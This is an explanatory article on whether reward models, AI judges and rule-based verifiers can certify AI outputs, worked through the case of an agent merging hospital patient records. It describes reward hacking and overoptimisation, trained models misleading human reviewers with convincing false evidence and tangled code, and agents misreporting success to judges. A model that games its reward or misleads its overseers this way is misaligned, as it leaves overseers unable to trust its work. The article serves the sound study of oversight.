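# Whether reward models can certify the outputs of AI systems, and the alternatives to certifying in advance

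## What it means to certify the output of a learned system

Certifying an output of an AI system means supplying evidence that it meets a stated requirement, in a form that someone other than the system's maker can check. The output may be an answer to a medical question, a piece of software or a command that changes a database. Engineers certify aircraft parts and electrical plugs by comparing them with a written standard. The comparison is harder with current AI systems because nobody wrote down step by step what the system should do. Developers use substitutes, such as a model that scores outputs, a panel that votes on them, or a fixed set of rules for reading them. Researchers disagree about whether any of these can certify an output before people rely on it, partly because they use the word "certify" loosely.

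### Behaviour without a line-by-line specification

A reviewer can check a conventional program by reading its code and comparing it with the requirement. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, developers train a model on examples instead of writing out its rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this training works. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, they reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. The result is a very long list of numbers that determines how the model behaves, but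 a reviewer cannot search it for a rule such as "never delete a patient's allergy list".

A *learned system* is a model of this kind or an agent that runs on one. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools (a web browser, a memory, a computer's controls) and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps. A human reader has a chance to notice a chatbot's mistake, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone notices it.

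### An example: merging duplicate patient records

Roughly 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). A duplicate can arise when a clerk fails to find a patient's existing record and opens a new one. The patient's allergy may then be in one record and the prescription in the other. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to remove the duplicates. The agent writes a script that runs overnight, looking for pairs of records that seem to belong to one person and merging each pair. Perhaps nobody at the hospital has read the script closely.

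The script can miss a match, which leaves the duplicate in place, or make a false match, which combines two people's histories in one record. ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025), a US government safety guide for electronic health records, calls this an "overlay". A false match is much worse than a missed one. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because they had opened someone else's record by mistake and followed the "do not resuscitate" order in it. No merge caused that death, but a false merge would put the wrong order in the right record, where even careful staff would find it and believe it.

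### Certificates, test scores and audit opinions

In ordinary commercial use, a certificate is a statement by an independent body. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines certification as a third party's attestation that an object fulfils specified requirements. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, uses a similar definition and adds that an independent evaluation must come first. Both definitions depend largely on who issues the statement. For learned systems, a stricter sense is more useful, in which the certificate is itself evidence that an outsider can check. A hospital learns little from a respected body's certificate for an AI-written script if the body only showed the script to another AI model and recorded its answer.

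A test score alone is not a certificate, because it records how a system did on a particular set of cases, and somebody still has to argue that those cases represent the ones that matter. *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that evaluations can prove the presence of problems but not their absence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real settings, and notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. An evaluation is broader than a test score and can examine a system through tests, attacks or expert review. It can describe the system in detail even if nobody has set a requirement for it to pass or fail.

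An audit opinion starts from a requirement but depends on professional judgement. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, explains that practitioners can offer "reasonable" assurance, or "limited" assurance based on less evidence, and that both carry some risk of a wrong conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar practice for AI companies, in which outsiders with access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims, and graded assurance levels would make clear what a reader must assume to trust the result. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Even an excellent audit of this kind could leave open whether a particular output, such as a script written by an agent, is correct.

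### Certifying an output, a system or a judge

Certifying an output means making a claim about one answer, script or action in one situation. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a scheme in which a program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a witness *w*, which is evidence that *y* is right. A separate checker accepts the three only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. For example, a program that reports that 8,051 is composite can return the factors 83 and 97 as its witness, and anyone can multiply them to check. The user does not have to trust the program or know how it found the factors.

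Certifying a system takes more than certifying a single output, because the claim covers everything the system would do over a whole range of inputs. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which programmers accept because they can prove that it puts every admissible list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. The claim has to include the range of inputs, which standards bodies call the scope, since the certificate doesn't apply outside it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) contrasts a fixed verifier, which would have to recognise all valid behaviour by general rules, with a proof attached to each instance. Anyone may still be able to check a system's outputs even if nobody could certify the system itself, as with the factoring program.

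If the judge that grades an output is itself a learned system, people can rely on its approval only as far as they understand its errors. Conventional checkers raise the same problem, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* addresses it by proving that the checker accepts exactly the valid witnesses. This is feasible because such checkers are small; *Provably safe systems* puts a proof verifier at a few hundred lines of human-written code. Nobody has a comparable proof for a judge with billions of weights. ISO/IEC calls attesting to an assessor's competence and impartiality "accreditation", as distinct from certification, and the distinction is worth keeping for AI judges too.

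### Sound, complete and tractable

A certifier is *sound* if it never approves anything that breaks the requirement, and *complete* if it never refuses anything that meets it. It is *tractable* if it is fast enough to run. Agarwal states these conditions formally for the certification of whole systems. Write θ for a system's weights, A(θ) for its true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ for the shortfall that people are willing to tolerate. Then:

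- soundness: if the certifier approves θ, then A(θ) ≥ 1 − δ;
- completeness: if A(θ) ≥ 1 − δ, then the certifier approves θ;
- tractability: the certifier finishes in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of θ.

A certifier is sound if every system it approves meets the requirement, and complete if it approves every system that meets the requirement. It is easy to have one property without the other. In Agarwal's toy example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds a threshold θ. The system must output 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be 0.05 or less. A certifier that approves everything is instantaneous and complete, but it is not sound. It correctly approves θ = 0.04, but it also approves θ = 0.99, which outputs 1 on only 1% of the range. Because it would approve any system, its approval gives no information about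 whether a system meets the requirement.

A certifier can be accurate and still useless. If 98 of every 100 merge scripts are fine, a certifier that approves everything is right 98% of the time, but it approves the two bad scripts in every 100 that the hospital wanted it to catch. A certifier that refuses everything is perfectly sound but equally useless. Between these extremes, a hospital would usually give up some completeness first, since a wrongly refused merge takes up some of a clerk's time, while a wrongly approved one mixes up two patients. Every method has to give something up to get all three properties, and Agarwal argues that no method can have all three over an open-ended range of inputs.

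### Proof, statistical bound, track record

Guarantees also differ in strength. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an ambitious approach in which a verifier shows that a system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on a probability.

A proof is the strongest form of certification because its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but the premises can be false. Suppose a proof shows that a script merges only records with the same name, birth date and social security number. The script could still merge the records of two patients who share a name and birth date if a clerk typed one patient's number into the other's file.

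A statistical bound allows for error but limits it. Suppose reviewers check 300 of the script's merges, chosen at random, and find no false matches. If the true rate of false matches were 1% or higher, a clean sample of that size would turn up less than 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049). The hospital can then state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. It must also state its assumptions that the draw was random, that future merges will resemble those in the sample, and that the reviewers were right. The last assumption is not trivial, because reviewers can disagree. When Barboi and colleagues had two people independently review each of 62,000 pairs of records, the two disagreed on 3.9% and a third person had to decide. A bound of 1% may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a hospital with 50,000 duplicates to merge could stay just inside it and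 mix up nearly 500 pairs of patients.

The weakest and most common guarantee is a record of past performance. In this case, the script has run at other hospitals and nobody has complained. People reasonably trust many things on this basis, but a false merge can go unnoticed for years, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence. The next hospital may also differ from the earlier ones. Barboi and colleagues ran one matching algorithm on data from several Indiana sources. When they split the results by sex, the share of declared matches that were true ranged from 80% to 98%.

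### Approval in advance and checks during operation

A certificate is usually issued before a system is used. The alternative, or the complement, is to check the system while it works. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for measures taken before or during operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for governance and review after the fact, which often serves to detect and repair failures. They argue that control without a human watching requires someone to define in advance what the system may and may not do. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) separates monitors that check an action before it executes from monitors that review it afterwards. In the hospital, the first kind could block a bad merge, while the second could only discover it after it had happened.

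Advance approval is most attractive where nobody can undo the action, but it depends on a forecast of the conditions the system will meet. CDT, a US advocacy group, told NTIA that assessments before deployment are insufficient because they may miss how a system behaves in a particular context. Conventional certification partly allows for this because assessors repeat their checks to keep a certificate valid, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it.

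The main candidates for approving outputs in advance are all judges of some kind. A *reward model* is a model trained on human or AI preferences to give outputs a numerical score. A *committee* is a set of judges, human or AI, with a rule for combining their verdicts. A *fixed interpretive scheme* is a set rule for deciding whether outputs or internal states meet the requirement, such as a grading rubric or a probe that looks for a telltale pattern in a model's internal activity. Großmann warns that reward models and written principles are stand-ins for what people want and may fail to capture it, which shifts the problem to getting the stand-in right.

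### What a certificate for the merge script would contain

Approval of "the script" is too vague to check. A certificate would have to name one version of the script and one state of the database, and establish at least this much:

1. Both records in every merged pair belonged to the same person.
2. Each merge had one source record and one surviving record, and every test result, prescription and note that pointed to the source now points to the survivor.
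3. The script changed nothing else.
4. The hospital can reverse any merge.
5. No clinician or other program relied on a record while it was half merged.

HL7, the standards body for health data, has published a merge operation for trial use that covers much of this. A server must reject a request if the identifiers it receives do not resolve to a single patient record, and it must redirect all references from the source record to the surviving one. HL7 also offers a preview that checks for errors without committing any changes, but cautions that it may not catch every cause of failure. The standard is looser on the last two items. It recommends recording that the merge took place, but the fuller list of moved items, which would help someone undo the merge, is optional. While the data are moving, the affected records may be in an indeterminate state, with no set order of updates, and HL7 only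 advises other programs to wait. A script could therefore follow the standard and still fail the hospital's requirement.

A programmer can write the conditions about references, side effects and reversal as precise tests on the database before and after the run. The condition about half-merged records needs a lock or a monitor during the run. Identity is harder because it is a fact about people, and reading the code can't establish whether two records with the same name and birthday belong to the same patient. The hospital could replace this condition with one that a program can test, such as agreement on name, birth date and social security number. The certificate would then cover only the substitute condition, and the hospital would still need separate evidence of how often that condition misidentifies patients.

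## What a reward model's score measures

A hospital that cannot pay someone to read every merge script might use a reward model to score the scripts, and run only those above some pass mark. Developers use reward models mainly to train other models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and did not design them for the hospital's purpose. They usually train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, which leaves open whether either output is acceptable.

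### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method for building a reward model. Developers collect prompts, generate at least two responses to each, and ask people which response is better. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers a response that names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source over one that says "Jacob Zuma". The developers then take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score r.

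A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If A and B have the same score, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher, 88% if A scores 2 points higher and 98% if A scores 4 points higher. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 if the rejected response leads by 2, so the pairs the model gets wrong influence training most.

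After training, developers usually use r without the comparisons. They may generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), or reward another model for producing outputs that score well.

### The missing zero point

Suppose two merge scripts score 5 and 3. The gap is 2, so the model predicts that raters would choose the first 88% of the time. Subtracting 100 from both scores gives −95 and −97, which leaves the gap and the prediction unchanged. The same is true of adding any constant c, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B), and c can be different for every prompt. All these versions of the score fit the raters' choices equally well, so no one can tell from those choices which version is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

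Zero is not a reliable pass mark for a reward model's scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model that scored most responses near −1, whether people had preferred or rejected them. With a pass mark of zero, most of the preferred responses would have failed.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Two scripts might both merge any records with the same name, while only one keeps a tidy log. Raters would reasonably prefer the script with the log, and a good reward model would score it higher, but the hospital should run neither. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that best-of-N sampling can select "the least bad of many poor options" for this reason. A ranking becomes an approval only when somebody adds a threshold, so asking whether the ranking alone is sound or complete makes no sense. The 88% is also not the probability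 that the first script is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step to convert scores into probabilities.

Giving each output a single score also requires preferences to add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 2. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly only if the gaps sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. Raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but developers still fit the model to their preferences.

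### Other kinds of judge

People use the term "reward model" for several kinds of model whose outputs mean different things. A process reward model grades each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Its scores can show which line of a calculation is wrong, but training it requires labels for the steps.

Developers can also prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge. It may compare two outputs, give a mark or answer "pass" or "fail", sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers call a model trained specifically for this a generative reward model. Nobody has established how good an output must be for such a judge to pass it, so a "pass" does not supply the missing zero point. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating scores from models that grade one response at a time mainly as rankings, unless someone has validated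 their calibration.

A rule-based verifier is a conventional program, such as a set of unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Its verdict has a fixed meaning, but only for what it tests. Such verifiers are also scarce. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that hand-written verifiers for agents that operate computers cover only a handful of selected tasks and cannot assess old recordings whose live environment no longer exists.

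### Accuracy on current benchmarks

The original RewardBench, from 2024, tested whether a reward model scored the better of two responses higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing would give 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. A small reward model from the developer Skywork had the best average, 84.1. It scored 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a rule-based verifier can check with one line of code. Most of the other leading models scored below 50 on precise instructions.

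The 2026 benchmarks are closer to the long outputs that people now want to certify. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 judges on picking and ranking research reports of similar length. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 averaged 62%, and the best trained scoring model reached 64%. Prompted language models did better, up to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That figure may be too high because a larger Gemini model supplied some of the reference scores, although human reviewers with doctoral training removed the cases where they flatly disagreed. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

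The results in *OSReward* are more relevant to a hospital with an agent. Sun and colleagues gave 27 judges the records of 1,019 agent runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, which human annotators had labeled as successes or failures. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified 89.7% of the runs correctly but approved about 11% of the failed ones. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, it approved about 30% of the failures, and its accuracy was 69.7%, roughly what a judge would get by answering "fail" every time.

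Across all the judges, wrongly accepting a run was three times as common as wrongly rejecting one, probably because the judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, far more than altering the images did. These judges tend to miss cases like an agent merging the wrong records and then reporting "all duplicates resolved".

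### Does a better judge train a better model?

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several responses, but a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks. When they used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. The researchers call benchmark accuracy necessary for good training but not sufficient. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among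 the top models.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in creative writing. They compared two kinds of judges that choose between two stories, those that reason first and those that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but the judges that answered at once trained the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. This result calls for caution because the two groups of judges also had different training methods, and "better" meant preferred by a larger model trained on Reddit votes. A limited follow-up with another model as the reference was inconclusive.

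A plausible explanation is that the writer's stories change during training until they no longer resemble those in the test. A writer can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called overoptimisation. A newly trained agent may likewise write merge scripts unlike any that researchers used to test the judge.

### What the labels leave out

Even a reward model that reproduced every human choice would inherit the limits of those choices. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the raters approved because the hand appeared to grasp the ball when it was only in front of it. In such cases the feedback reflects what the raters believed had happened. The same problem arises when raters see everything but cannot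 assess it, as with a difficult mathematical proof. Lang and Forré propose modelling the raters' beliefs, so that developers can treat the approval as approval of grasping the ball and not of placing the hand in front of it. The proposal is so far theoretical, and it depends on describing those beliefs well enough.

Raters also disagree, and a single score averages the disagreement away. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of about 0.4, whether everyone was nearly indifferent or a large minority thought A was terrible. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at datasets where several people had rated the same response on a scale from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, and correctness ratings in 42%. The disagreement about correctness is more worrying for certification, since correctness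 is less a matter of taste.

One alternative is a model that outputs a spread of possible scores. Its accuracy on one helpfulness test rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when it skipped the 30% of comparisons it was least certain about. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) suggests keeping several reward functions whose disagreements match those among people. Both approaches preserve information that a single score discards, but someone still has to decide what to do when the raters are split.

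Other flaws can't be detected from the fit. Hurried raters may favour a familiar format or a short answer. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, if they do this consistently, their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even where the resulting ranking is the reverse of the one they would have given after careful thought.

Revel and colleagues developed a way to detect what a reward model has picked up, intentionally or not. They took a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic and had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts for 19 features. Developers wanted the reward model to learn two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoiler" features that it might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributes to the score:

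r(text) = prompt effect + Σ β(feature) × (1 if the text has the feature, otherwise 0) + error

The coefficient β is the *feature imprint*, the number of points that a feature adds when the others stay the same. The researchers compared a reward model trained on this dataset with an earlier version that was not. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the training largely worked as intended. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an advantage of 0.81 turns an even choice into a predicted preference of 69%.

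The trained model also scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked as the humans did. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on only 34% of the pairs that both versions ranked against the human label, which suggests that some of the labels were doubtful and that not every disagreement was the model's mistake. The method applies to newer reward models, but the percentages may not, because this model was small by current standards.

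### A training signal, and ways to add a threshold

Defenders of reward models can fairly say that nobody promised they could certify outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), an early and influential proposal, presented reward modelling as a way to train agents. It warned that the approach was not guaranteed to succeed, and proposed design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees as grounds for trusting the result. A training signal can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that it pushes the model in the right direction on average. This is a good defence of using reward models in training, but not of using the same score to decide which outputs to release, because each wrong approval then matters by itself.

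Rho and Lee partly supply the missing zero point by letting raters reject all the responses and setting the score of that option to zero. A score of 2 then means that a rater shown only that response would accept it about 88% of the time. In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, a system that used this score to withhold weak responses made 70% fewer false acceptances than ordinary best-of-N sampling. However, the threshold reflects what raters will tolerate for a given prompt, so a false merge that they cannot see would still pass.

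*Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a "safe" or "unsafe" label to each response. Its "cost model" learns as though raters had also compared every response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparisons outweigh the labels in training, since nine responses to a prompt yield 36 comparisons but only nine labels. The comparisons also force the model to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. In the 2025 paper's examples, the older cost model rated harmless responses as unsafe, apparently because they contained words such as "lock picking". The paper recommends training a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier instead.

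Developers can also keep an existing reward model and choose a cut-off using outputs with trusted labels. *WildReward* (2026) ignored every comparison with a score gap below 0.2, which left about half of them, and the model still got 13% of those wrong. A hospital that set a pass mark for merge scripts this way could estimate how many bad scripts would pass, as long as later scripts resembled the ones used to set the mark.

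## What happens when a system is optimised against its reward model

Later scripts may stop resembling the ones that the hospital used to set its pass mark if a developer trains the script-writing agent to earn higher scores from the same reward model. The argument that the score then loses its value as evidence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The judge is accurate on the outputs on which people tested it.
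2. Optimisation moves the generator towards other outputs.
3. Among those outputs, optimisation favours the ones that the judge overrates.
4. Therefore, the judge's earlier accuracy no longer shows that a high score means high quality.

This conclusion means only that the old evidence about the judge no longer applies. The outputs may or may not get worse, depending on the judge's mistakes and on how hard the developer optimises.

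### Testing the premises

The first premise assumes too much, since even the best judge in the OSReward tests approved some failed agent runs before anyone had trained an agent against it.

The second premise is true almost by definition. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights so that it produces different outputs. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the weights, but users see only the top-scoring outputs, which are not typical of the generator. Researchers measure the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely an output is under the new generator than under the old one, expressed in nats. The standard formula for best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so picking the best of 10 outputs gives a divergence of 1.4 nats and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning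 from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that as ordinary reinforcement learning moved a generator further from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the new outputs fell towards 50%, which is no better than chance.

The third premise follows from how selection works. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated random error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Outputs that score 4 points above average are, on average, 2 points above average in true quality, and the other 2 points are error. More generally, the average share of the lead that comes from true quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). This kind of error makes high-scoring outputs look better than they are, but true quality still rises with the score on average.

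Quality falls only if the judge makes larger mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the judge learns to reward length, and the generator then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. The third premise would not hold for a judge that ranked all generators in the same order as true quality does, but nobody can confirm this for a judge trained on a finite set of preferences.

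### The overoptimisation law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how optimising against a reward model affects true quality. Having people grade enough outputs would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, and optimised a generator against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

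Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R(d) the gain in gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the judge's mistakes offset that improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

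If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-N sampling is d − 0.25d². This peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 148 samples.

| Samples (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

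Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. A hospital that picked the best of 1,000 scripts would lose little compared with the ideal. But it would be wrong to conclude from the winning script's higher score that the script was better than the top-scoring one out of 148.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer, and more training data generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The size of the generator mattered surprisingly little. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the law might not hold for models that could.

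### What later work confirmed and revised

Ono and colleagues found similar declines with newer models. On AlpacaFarm, a test of general instructions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the reference answers 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 26.9% afterwards. The win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 47.9% to 42.3%.

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

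gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer can gain by optimising further. If the data term is smaller, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling, however cleverly the developer uses the data.

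Because the data term is a logarithm, extra data quickly becomes less useful. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Raising the ceiling by about 41% would require squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This part of the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, and about 95% to 96% when simulated rater noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a generator. Nobody has yet tested the law with human raters.

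### Why low error does not guarantee low regret

These experiments don't show whether a more accurate reward model would solve the problem. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas (2025) describes a theorem, proved with Leon Lang and four other co-authors, that shows the limits of what accuracy can guarantee. A generator's *regret* is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A developer chooses a tolerated error ε and a tolerated regret L. A training distribution is *safe* if every reward model with average error below ε on it leads to a generator with regret below L.

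A training distribution that gives every possible output some probability is safe if ε is small enough. But ε has to shrink with the probability of the rarest output, and a language model can produce so many different texts that some are extraordinarily rare.

For any fixed ε, the training distribution is unsafe if two conditions hold:

- some generator has a regret of at least L;
- the outputs of that generator make up less than a fraction ε of the training distribution.

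Suppose a reward model is exactly right about everything except some rare, bad outputs, which it scores highest. Its average error is tiny because it is rarely wrong. However, a generator that maximises its score will produce only those bad outputs.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 training scripts merges records on name alone but has a long, reassuring comment at the top. If a reward model overrates this style by a full point on a scale from 0 to 1 and is otherwise perfect, its average error is 0.00001. A test on 10,000 random scripts would have about a 90% chance of containing no scripts in this style. With enough non-overlapping bad styles, no training distribution is safe, because none can give all of them enough weight. Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji.

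A version of the theorem covers RLHF with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts points as the generator moves away from the starting model. The training distribution is still unsafe if, for every prompt, the starting model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. The penalty does not prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. If the generator always gives an answer that the starting model gives 1 time in 100,000, the KL divergence is 11.5 nats. At 0.1 points per nat, the penalty is 1.15 points, which an overrating of 2 points more than offsets. For rarer answers, the overrating needed grows slowly, while its effect on the reward model's average error shrinks quickly.

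The main objection is that the theorem describes the worst case. It shows that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to find it, and deep learning often does much better than worst-case theory suggests. Lukas accepts this and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The objection is weaker for certification, because one reward model that passes the accuracy test and leads to a bad generator is enough to show that the test is unsound.

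### Do people get fooled too?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people can catch bad outputs that fool a reward model by reading them. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for being right. For the stories, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

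| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the tests people thought to run. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

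Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. They reran the experiment with the general reward, full stories, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

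Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many companies also shorten inputs to save computing power. The team said it had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to check long documents. This fairly describes some workplaces, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning either choice.

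The critics' explanation is also incomplete, because missing text alone does not account for the original result. When they went back to the shortened stories while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. They also did not repeat the human study.

The programming result has held up better. About 30% of the problems were too long for the model's input, and Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect. Merge scripts are also more like programs than like questions about stories. A hospital reviewer who runs a few simple tests on each script should take this result seriously, although it comes from small models and ten student reviewers.

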